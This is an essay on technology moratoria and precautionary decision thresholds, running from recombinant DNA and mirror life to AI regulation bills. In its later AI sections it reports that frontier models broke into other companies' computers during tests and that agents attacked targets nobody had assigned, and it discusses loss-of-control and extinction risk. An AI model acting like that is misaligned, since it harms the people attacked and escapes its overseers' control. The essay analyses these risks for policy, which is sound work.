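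In the letter, they asked for a halt only to the experiments they thought most dangerous: those using animal tumour viruses and those that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* recounts. They also asked for a committee to draft safety rules and a conference to discuss them. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

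The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more tightly sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines for the scientists it funded. The adaptive regulation that replaced the halt started strict, but tests then suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its advance approval.

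The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists knew one another and depended on public grants. Waiting also required little sacrifice, because most experiments could continue under the letter and everyone knew the pause was temporary. In 1939, by contrast, physicists tried to stop publishing results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, but a French team published anyway.

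Berg's timing also helped, because nobody yet had a product to lose, although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Two years later investors were backing Genentech, the first big company in the field. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene broke NIH guidelines by using a piece of carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. A moratorium might have been much harder to keep by then.

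### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, sometimes to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011, two teams reported making bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed a year later.

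In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It did so after a series of accidents in its own laboratories that year, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and NIH later let about half of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began sending the riskiest proposals to a special committee before funding them. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, because it depended on funding agencies to refer them.

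In 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader review system, due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime. The officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

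The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, almost 11 months late. It combines a ban with a review. Federal agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of making an organism more dangerous, if the result could seriously harm society. They may fund research that only might do so, once an independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. Scientists whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban has no end date, but officials must review the policy at least every four years.

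Older rules relied on a list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). That should help with organisms nobody thought to list, but it also requires more judgement. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House promised to discourage the "subjective interpretation" that let researchers evade oversight, but researchers now have to decide whether a bad result has a "non-trivial likelihood". An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

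The biggest gap is privately funded work, which the U.S. Government acknowledges it would need new legislation to stop. For now, institutions that take federal money must report such work, and others are only encouraged to follow the rules. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the new reviews are running.

Nobody can say whether either halt prevented an accident. Serious laboratory accidents are rare enough that three years without one would have been likely anyway, and the 2014 pause did not apply to other countries. The clearest result of that pause was the review system, though very little research then went through it.

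### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes the resulting child's DNA, and the child can pass those changes on. In 2015 a UNESCO panel called for a halt (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). Later that year, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed.

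The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui went ahead with heritable editing, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered with the editing tool CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV (Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third edited child was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already keep a father from passing on the virus, so his infection was not a good reason for the experiment. He Jiankui served three years in prison, and China changed its law. He has since returned to gene editing research without government support, according to Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

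In 2019 several leading scientists proposed a formal moratorium. Countries would agree not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met", as BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports. Other scientists, including David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974, thought a moratorium was too rigid.

The call for a moratorium came again in May 2025, this time from three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy, including the companies that develop it. They asked for ten years, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They cited the lack of evidence that embryo editing is safe, the small number of people who would need it, and the lack of agreement on its ethics (ISCT (2025)). They repeated the call that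 November because companies were promoting the technology as ready, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026) made much the same case in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

The call for a 10-year ban on heritable genome editing has no legal force, according to BioNews, but the United States, most of Europe and many other countries already ban the practice (Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). The only publicly known cases are the three children born from embryos that He Jiankui edited. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few have much reason to break the rules.

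One person, He Jiankui, broke the rules against heritable human gene editing. The halt survived because the harm was small, limited to three children and possibly their descendants. If he had instead used a recipe for a pandemic pathogen, that single breach in ten years would have been a total failure.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life almost exclusively uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, as ZME Science explains. Chemists can already make some of the reversed versions, which might become useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be a whole organism, such as a bacterium, built from reversed parts.

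In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, published a warning in *Science*. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and that nobody should create one. Their main fear, according to the Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024), was that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, and in mirror bacteria these shapes would be reversed. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack them either. If mirror bacteria escaped and spread, nobody could recapture them.

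Scientists sometimes design bacteria to die outside the laboratory, for instance by making them depend on an artificial nutrient. According to ITC.ua, the 38 did not trust such safeguards enough to make an exception for bacteria that had them. Kate Adamala, one of the group, had already given up her work in the field. She argued that there was still time to talk.

Much of the case for stopping work on mirror bacteria before they exist is that no company sells them, no patient depends on them, and few laboratories have the skills to work towards them. Chemists can also make mirror molecules without mirror organisms, so a ban on the organisms would not remove the main medical benefit. In Collingridge's terms, the technology is still easy to control, and unusually for this stage, there is already a fairly specific account of how it would do harm.

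Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would do well in the wild, because much of the available food would have the wrong handedness. The 38 answered that some nutrients have no handedness, and that someone could engineer the bacteria to eat ordinary sugars. Other critics worry that restrictions will spread to harmless chemistry. The hard case is a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Researchers have not agreed on whether to restrict it.

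Scientific bodies have mostly supported the warning about mirror life. A statement from a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar opposed creating it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UK Research and Innovation, which funds British science, went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes these steps and quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. UNU quotes a UN scientific advisory brief that calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

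The strongest government measure against mirror organisms so far appears to be a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which lists their creation among the work that federal agencies may not fund. Like the rest of the policy, the footnote does not bind privately funded laboratories.

### Golden Rice

The estimate Ronald Bailey cited of the healthy life lost in India because Golden Rice was delayed comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. They used an earlier study of the illness that vitamin A deficiency causes in India and assumed that farmers could have started growing Golden Rice in 2002. They compared this with a 2012 start, using the more pessimistic of two forecasts of how much the rice would help. They estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life, giving later years slightly less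 weight than earlier ones. The figure includes both years lived with blindness or illness and years lost to early death.

They also worked out how large the Indian government's worries must have been to justify waiting:

1. The rice was worth $2.76 billion to India, after subtracting the cost of introducing it.
2. The government expected to wait about ten years for an answer and saw an even chance that its worries would prove groundless. On those assumptions, waiting was worth $1.07 billion.
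3. Waiting therefore made sense only if the government put the possible harm above the difference, about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years.

This sum is the amount that would make the delay rational in Wesseler and Zilberman's model. They treat it as a measure of how powerful the rice's opponents were, which seems too strong because the model leaves out the possibility that the government had nothing ready to approve.

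The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover think that is roughly what happened. In 2016 they found little evidence that activists were to blame (WashU 2016). The rice had not done well in Philippine test plots, and nobody had applied for approval there. Breeders had been crossing it into local varieties since 2001, but more than 14 years later even the best versions yielded less than the same rice without the new trait (WashU's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*). In 2020 Stone and Glover called the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly" (WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020)). By then the Philippines had greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

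Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation was one reason it was late. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, which is expensive, so breeders worked with one insertion at a time instead of testing many side by side. Wesseler and Zilberman added that their estimate was for India, where vitamin A deficiency was worse than in the Philippines and opposition was strong.

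This is a reasonable point, but anyone who makes it has to accept that the rice wasn't ready. The 1.4 million years are better understood as the loss from not having Golden Rice than as the loss from forbidding it. Regulation caused some of that loss, but neither side has measured how much.

A clearer case of a halt came later in the Philippines, whose regulators in 2021 were the first in the world to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. In April 2024 a court revoked the permit until government agencies submitted proof of safety, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" (Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*). That phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, but the court used it to require proof of safety first, which is a much stronger rule than the Declaration's.

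The government's rice institute appealed the ruling, and the Supreme Court was still considering the case in December 2025, the Manila Bulletin (2025) reported. The ruling stopped one crop but did not end the technology. In April 2026 regulators approved a different engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

### Japan's reactors

Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. By May 2012 the country had shut down every reactor. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, which cost about 3.1 trillion yen more a year, and raised their prices.

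Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because of the higher electricity prices. Prices had been similar across the country before the accident. Afterwards they rose most in some of the regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. The increase was 38% in Tokyo and 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. The three economists used these differences to estimate how the price increases affected deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014.

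Neidell and colleagues found that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%, and by more in winter, when most Japanese homes use electric heating. Deaths rose in very cold weather, especially where electricity had become expensive. In the 21 cities studied, there were about 320 extra deaths a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. These cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. The researchers compared the extra deaths with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the nuclear shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

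That conclusion depends on scaling up the city figures to include smaller towns, which may have different homes, heating and weather. The 1,280 deaths in the cities alone are slightly fewer than the study's estimate of 1,362 deaths from the accident. When the study came out in a journal two years later as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), its abstract no longer included the comparison.

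The government also ran large campaigns asking people to save electricity, for example by setting their air conditioners no lower than 28°C. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, calculated that higher prices explain just 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. They compared regions with different savings targets and linked the campaigns to about 7,710 early deaths a year, with the risk rising most in hot weather. But other researchers found that heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9% in the areas that cut their electricity use most. These results differ too widely to put much trust in any one total.

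The comparison with the accident is also the wrong way to judge the decision, because the Fukushima accident had already happened when Japan closed its other reactors. The closures could only prevent a future accident, so the deaths they caused should be weighed against the deaths a second accident might have caused, multiplied by its probability. Nobody knows that figure well. The evacuation was itself a precaution, so its 1,232 deaths are partly another example of caution doing harm.

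The estimates leave out air pollution from the extra fuel, which would add to the toll. When Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima, economists put the cost at roughly $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by dirtier air. The shutdown in Japan very likely killed some people, though the number is uncertain. A slower shutdown would have given power companies time to replace the lost power and the government time to help poorer households with their heating bills.

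Neidell and colleagues point out that these deaths go largely unnoticed because nobody can trace a particular death to an electricity bill. The harm from a halt can be as diffuse as the harm from car exhaust, so a government that halts a technology also has to monitor the effects of the halt.

### Why some halts held

| Halt | Who had to comply | Money at stake | Substitute | Condition for ending | What happened |
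|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Little | Other experiments | A conference within months | Held, then gave way to review |
| Pathogen research, 2014–17 | Federally funded laboratories | Research grants | Safer ways to study the same viruses | A new review policy | Held for the work it covered |
| Heritable genome editing | Laboratories and clinics worldwide | Some, and growing | Embryo testing | Evidence of safety and broad agreement | One known breach |
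| Mirror life | A few laboratories | Very little | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Convincing evidence of safety | No organism exists |
| Golden Rice in the Philippines, since 2024 | Mainly public institutes | Little | Supplements and fortified food | Proof of safety | In court |
| Japan's reactors | A few power companies | Trillions of yen | Imported fuel | New safety rules | Held for years, then partly lifted |

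Six cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that the number of people who have to comply matters more than the amount of money at stake. Japan's power companies lost enormous sums and still obeyed, because there were only a few of them and nobody can run a reactor in secret. He Jiankui had far less to gain, but he needed only a laboratory, some embryos and a few willing couples. As long as training takes huge numbers of chips, a ban on superintelligence would also cover only a few companies and be hard to evade in secret, but those companies could move abroad, unlike power stations.

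Substitutes make a halt easier to accept, as they did when governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, but they don't make it harmless. When Japan halted nuclear power, it had a substitute, and most of the harm came from the substitute's cost and pollution.

Stating a condition for ending a halt helps it end if someone is responsible for meeting that condition by a certain date. Berg's group asked for a conference and got one within seven months. The American suspension of 2025 also had a deadline, but the officials who missed it faced no consequences, and the scientists kept waiting. Halts that require proof of safety are the least likely to end, since opponents can always ask for another study.

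How easy a halt is to keep has little to do with how dangerous the technology is. A single court ruling stopped Golden Rice, though the evidence that it is dangerous is weak. Mirror life could be far more dangerous, and for now it is easy to stop, for much the same reasons as recombinant DNA research was in 1974. But biologists had to pause that research for only seven months. If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, people will have to avoid making them for as long as there is no defence against them, while the tools for building cells get cheaper and more laboratories learn to use them.

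## Where the threshold for stronger measures lies

Stopping work on mirror life now would mean giving up little, but that alone does not justify stopping it. Governments also have to judge when a danger is so severe and likely that watching for harm and correcting it will not be enough. Some philosophers and lawyers would decide by looking at the worst case, while economists usually compare costs and benefits. Members of the US Congress have begun to write their own thresholds for stronger measures on AI.

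### Choosing by the worst case

In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, proposed a "core precautionary principle". It uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin on its own leads to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the worst outcome of a flight is a fatal crash, so maximin favours the dull job however unlikely a crash is.

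Gardiner therefore limited maximin to decisions that meet four conditions. He took the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls.

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or people have good reason to distrust the figures they have.
2. The cautious option guarantees an outcome good enough that people care little about gaining more.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that people cannot accept.
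4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The New Yorker's choice fails this test because airlines have well-known safety records and the better job matters a great deal. The decision whether to publish the pandemic recipe passes, since nobody knows how many readers would use the recipe, keeping it secret sacrifices little, and a pandemic is both unacceptable and realistic. It is harder to say whether superintelligence passes, because people disagree about the second condition. Someone who expects superintelligence to produce a vaccine against every virus would see caution as a large sacrifice, while someone who thinks ordinary AI could do most of that would see it as a small one.

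*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that a single rule explains people's precautions. In its example, a ship's captain might post a lookout, carry a second compass and stay well away from rocks, and it makes little sense to ask which of these is the strongest form of precaution. This is a fair objection to calling Gardiner's rule the core of precaution, but the rule could still be right for decisions that meet its conditions.

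*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) also examines a logical problem with cruder rules. Suppose a doctor ranks treatments only by their chance of causing a catastrophe. Two drugs each have a 1% chance of killing the patient, but one cures most people and the other cures hardly anyone. The doctor's rule permits either drug, which is inconsistent with the view, held by nearly everyone, that a doctor should choose the drug more likely to work, other things being equal. Stewart proves that such conflicts remain even when people cannot compare all the probabilities or outcomes. A supporter of precaution could use the chance of a cure to break ties, but Stewart has a second proof for a rule that does not cover ties. Gardiner's rule seems less vulnerable to this problem, because it applies only when people care little about the extra gains.

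### How plausible a catastrophe must be

Without Gardiner's fourth condition, anyone could block a technology by imagining a disaster, and anyone else could block the precaution by imagining a disaster it might cause. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster has tried to explain what makes a catastrophe realistic enough to count.

Hopster would first ask whether a danger is scientifically credible, and only then how severe it would be. Fears that 5G phone networks will ruin the health of whole populations call for no precautions, because no credible science supports them, however terrible the harm would be. If a danger is credible, Hopster would require less further evidence the more severe it is. For example, if scientists had good grounds for fearing that a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight could do catastrophic harm, he would accept even limited further evidence as a reason to hold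 it back.

Hopster would use precaution only where probabilities are unreliable, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis elsewhere. Suppose scientists can say only that the chance of a disaster is between 0.001% and 10%. An economist might pick the most plausible figure in that range. Hopster would plan for 10%, if the evidence supports the whole range.

People also have to allow for doubts about the evidence. If a climate model gives an 18% chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and scientists have only 50% confidence in the model, multiplying the two gives 9%. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object to lowering the figure this way, since low confidence in a model is a reason for more caution. Hopster answers that people should first widen the worst case to allow for their doubts, for example by planning for a two-metre rise in the North Sea instead of one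 metre, and that any further doubt then does make the worst case less credible.

He is right that doubt cannot make every disaster more likely. But the 9% from multiplying is a minimum, because it leaves out the chance that the ice sheet collapses even if the model is wrong.

Hopster sets no numerical threshold. He suggests looking for a mechanism that scientists understand, independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts and similar past events. The pandemic recipe does well on all of these. Superintelligence has no precedent and experts disagree about it, though many take the danger seriously.

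### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein, who had argued that strong precaution forbids every option, later offered two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), one for harm that people cannot reverse and one for harm on an enormous scale. The two kinds of harm do not always occur together. The extinction of a rare beetle is irreversible but hardly a catastrophe, and a country can recover from a catastrophic financial crash.

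The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is. They should then give something up now to keep the power to prevent the harm later. This rule is based on option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

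Sunstein gives three reasons for the second principle. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely but enormous disaster. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a disaster will kill 100 million people amounts to 10,000 deaths a year on average, but voters are unlikely to worry about it as much as a disease that kills 10,000 people every year. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. Third, sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

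Both principles have limits. Sunstein warns that every option, including regulation, may cause irreversible harm, and that removing the worst case can do more damage than it prevents. Japan removed the danger of another meltdown when it closed its reactors, but the higher electricity prices very likely caused deaths. An official who takes these warnings seriously has to consider a precaution's drawbacks and how much risk it removes, and so returns to the economists' method.

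### A break-even calculation

Suppose a technology has some yearly chance *p* of causing a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. A ban would cost $100 billion a year and remove half the risk. A resilience programme of better hospitals, stockpiles and repairs would cost $20 billion a year and remove 40%. Each measure is worth its cost when

*p* × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > yearly cost

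The ban beats doing nothing when *p* is above 0.2%, or 1 in 500, the point at which *p* × 0.5 × $100 trillion equals $100 billion. The programme's threshold is only 0.05%, where *p* × 0.4 × $100 trillion equals $20 billion.

The choice between the ban and the programme depends on whether the ban's extra protection is worth its extra cost. The ban costs $80 billion more and removes another 10% of the risk. That protection is worth *p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion, which equals $80 billion when *p* is 0.8%, so the ban is better only when *p* is above 0.8%. Someone who compared the ban only with doing nothing might adopt it at 0.5%, where the programme is the better choice.

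A government could also adopt both the ban and the programme. If the programme removes 40% of the risk the ban leaves, 30% of the original risk remains. The table shows the cost of each policy plus the average yearly loss that remains, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Resilience programme | 80 | 320 | 620 |
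| Ban | 150 | 350 | 600 |
| Both | 150 | 270 | 420 |
| Ban that removes only 5% of the risk | 195 | 575 | 1,050 |

Once the programme is running, adding the ban is worthwhile above about 0.33%, a much lower threshold than if the government had to choose between the two.

The last row could describe a ban that honest people obey but dangerous people ignore. Such a ban beats doing nothing only if the yearly risk exceeds 2%, ten times the earlier threshold. It never beats the programme, because it costs more and removes less of the risk. Adding it to the programme is worthwhile only if the yearly risk exceeds 3.3%. The share of the risk a ban would remove matters as much as the size of the risk, though debates about bans tend to focus on size.

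The size of the loss affects the thresholds in the same way. A loss ten times as large would cut every threshold to a tenth, and there is no agreed dollar figure for human extinction.

The rules for worst cases give different answers here. Suppose experts' estimates of *p* range from 0.01% to 1%. Doing nothing is cheapest at the low end, and doing both is cheapest at the high end. Someone who gave the two ends equal weight would use an average of about 0.5% and do both. Hopster would plan for the high end and also do both.

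Maximin gives the strange result that the government should do nothing. The catastrophe remains possible under every policy, so the worst outcome is always a loss of $100 trillion plus whatever the government has spent, and doing nothing costs least. Gardiner's rule would not apply, since no policy guarantees an acceptable outcome. It is useful when people can rule out a catastrophe, for instance by never making a mirror bacterium, but not when they can only make one less likely.

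*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) offers a compromise that gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. A cautious person might weight the good outcome by the square of its probability and give the remaining weight to the bad one. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 99.5%, its square is about 99%, so the disaster gets a weight of about 1% instead of 0.5%. In the worked case, this halves the thresholds to about 0.1% for preferring the ban to doing nothing and 0.4% for preferring it to the programme.

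The square is only an illustration, because Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are. But when policy makers choose for people whose attitude to risk they don't know, including future generations, she thinks they should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could hold. Under that assumption, large sacrifices are worth making to avoid even a fairly small chance of climate disaster, though they still count as losses.

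### What more income is worth

So far a dollar has counted the same whoever has it, but an extra thousand dollars matters much less to a millionaire than to a poor family. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built this into a model of AI that could make people rich or kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, assumes for illustration that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. People should keep using it while

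yearly growth > yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life

The last term is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, or about six times as much. Since 10% is more than 1% × 6, people should start using AI. As they get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop when that ratio reaches ten.

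How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls.

| What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, people should not start in any of these cases, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

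The second row differs so much from the first because it puts a ceiling on wellbeing. If a year of life today is worth 6, no amount of money can raise it above 7. Someone choosing between today's income forever and a gamble on unlimited wealth would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death. In the model, incomes grow by 2% a year even without AI, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%.

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. Jones considers AI that brings 10% growth but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Under the second row's assumption, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%. Extra money is worth less the more people have, but extra years of life keep their value, so people can weigh them directly against the risk of dying. Many experts guess that there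 is a 10% chance AI will cause extinction, which falls between these two limits.

Jones does not claim to have worked out whether to stop AI. His model counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. It also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. Because poorer people gain more from extra income, they would accept a bigger gamble than rich people, so any single limit imposes some people's attitude to risk on others.

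### Amodei's two stages

AI companies have begun to propose their own thresholds, based on what their models can do. The most debated one comes from Amodei's June 2026 essay. In 2023 and 2024, he thought it was too early for binding rules, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and legislators might have regulated the wrong things. He wanted companies to disclose their safety tests, so that later laws could rest on evidence.

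By June he thought the evidence had arrived, chiefly in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He now compares AI to cars, drugs and aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Under his proposal, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests, as new aircraft do, for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these four risks, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

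In the second stage, AI would look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei thinks this might happen relatively soon and would justify more aggressive measures. He gives the example of severe biological risk, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who favour extraordinary measures where they would stop. It is equally fair to ask Amodei what would trigger such measures, since he does not specify them or the evidence that would show the second stage had begun.

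Amodei also has a commercial interest, because his company sells AI and would have to compete under these rules. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that the rules would shut out start-ups and open-weight models. His example of a ten-person start-up is weak, since such a firm could rarely afford to train a model large enough for the rules to cover. His argument has more force for developers of large open-weight models, who cannot reverse a release. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to check his argument, but it does not make it wrong.

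Using computing power as a trigger is a problem whatever his motives. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that regulators like such measures because they are easy to define, but that they are often poor guides to harm. The same model can write children's stories or screen job applicants, with quite different dangers, so Wang and colleagues would mostly regulate uses. That seems right for hiring software, but it helps less with a model that breaks into other companies' computers during a test, before it has any customers. A fixed limit on computing power would also miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, for the reason Toner gives.

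Other critics think Amodei has asked for too little, too late. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Miotti would ban superintelligence outright instead of waiting for a second stage.

A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models and suggested a "speed limit" on AI that helps to build better AI (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). One of his reasons was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, but now believed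 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic's CEO called for slower AI development but did not want companies to stop training models, The Business Times reports in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. President Trump dismissed the appeal and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

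### Three American bills

In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, which Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes. By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for compulsory rules, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

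| Proposal | Who tests the models | What triggers government action |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | A finding of danger; the July version required an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Any release of an advanced model, which would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft by two Democrats and a Republican) | Government staff inside the companies | A model that fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous, before the company releases it or uses it internally |

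The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, companies that train the most capable models would publish information about them, plan for severe risks and report incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The word "imminent" in that version is a weakness because officials might not be able to show that a catastrophe was imminent until they had very little time to stop it, and a company could challenge them if they acted sooner.

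The MONITOR Act avoids this by requiring companies to get approval before each release of an advanced model. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' computers during tests, so a trigger at release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act goes further by covering models that companies use only internally. It would also let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require people to oversee AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated research.

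The SAFE AI Act's main drawback is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other rules would start after 18 months. By comparison, an open-weight model took a little over five months to match Mythos Preview.

All three proposals leave the decision to officials' judgement, and none sets a probability. That is understandable, since nobody can measure the probability well. But it means two Commerce Secretaries could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

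### Six tests

Officials who cannot estimate the probability of harm can still ask other questions about a technology and get more reliable answers. The table applies six of these questions to four cases, and its last row shows where experts disagree.

| Test | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear material | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the worst case | Worldwide damage to health and crops | Destroyed cities, or a nuclear war | Deadly infections in people, animals and plants worldwide | Estimates range from serious cyberattacks to human extinction |
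| Reversibility | The ozone layer recovers over decades | None after an explosion | Probably none after an escape | A company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall open weights |
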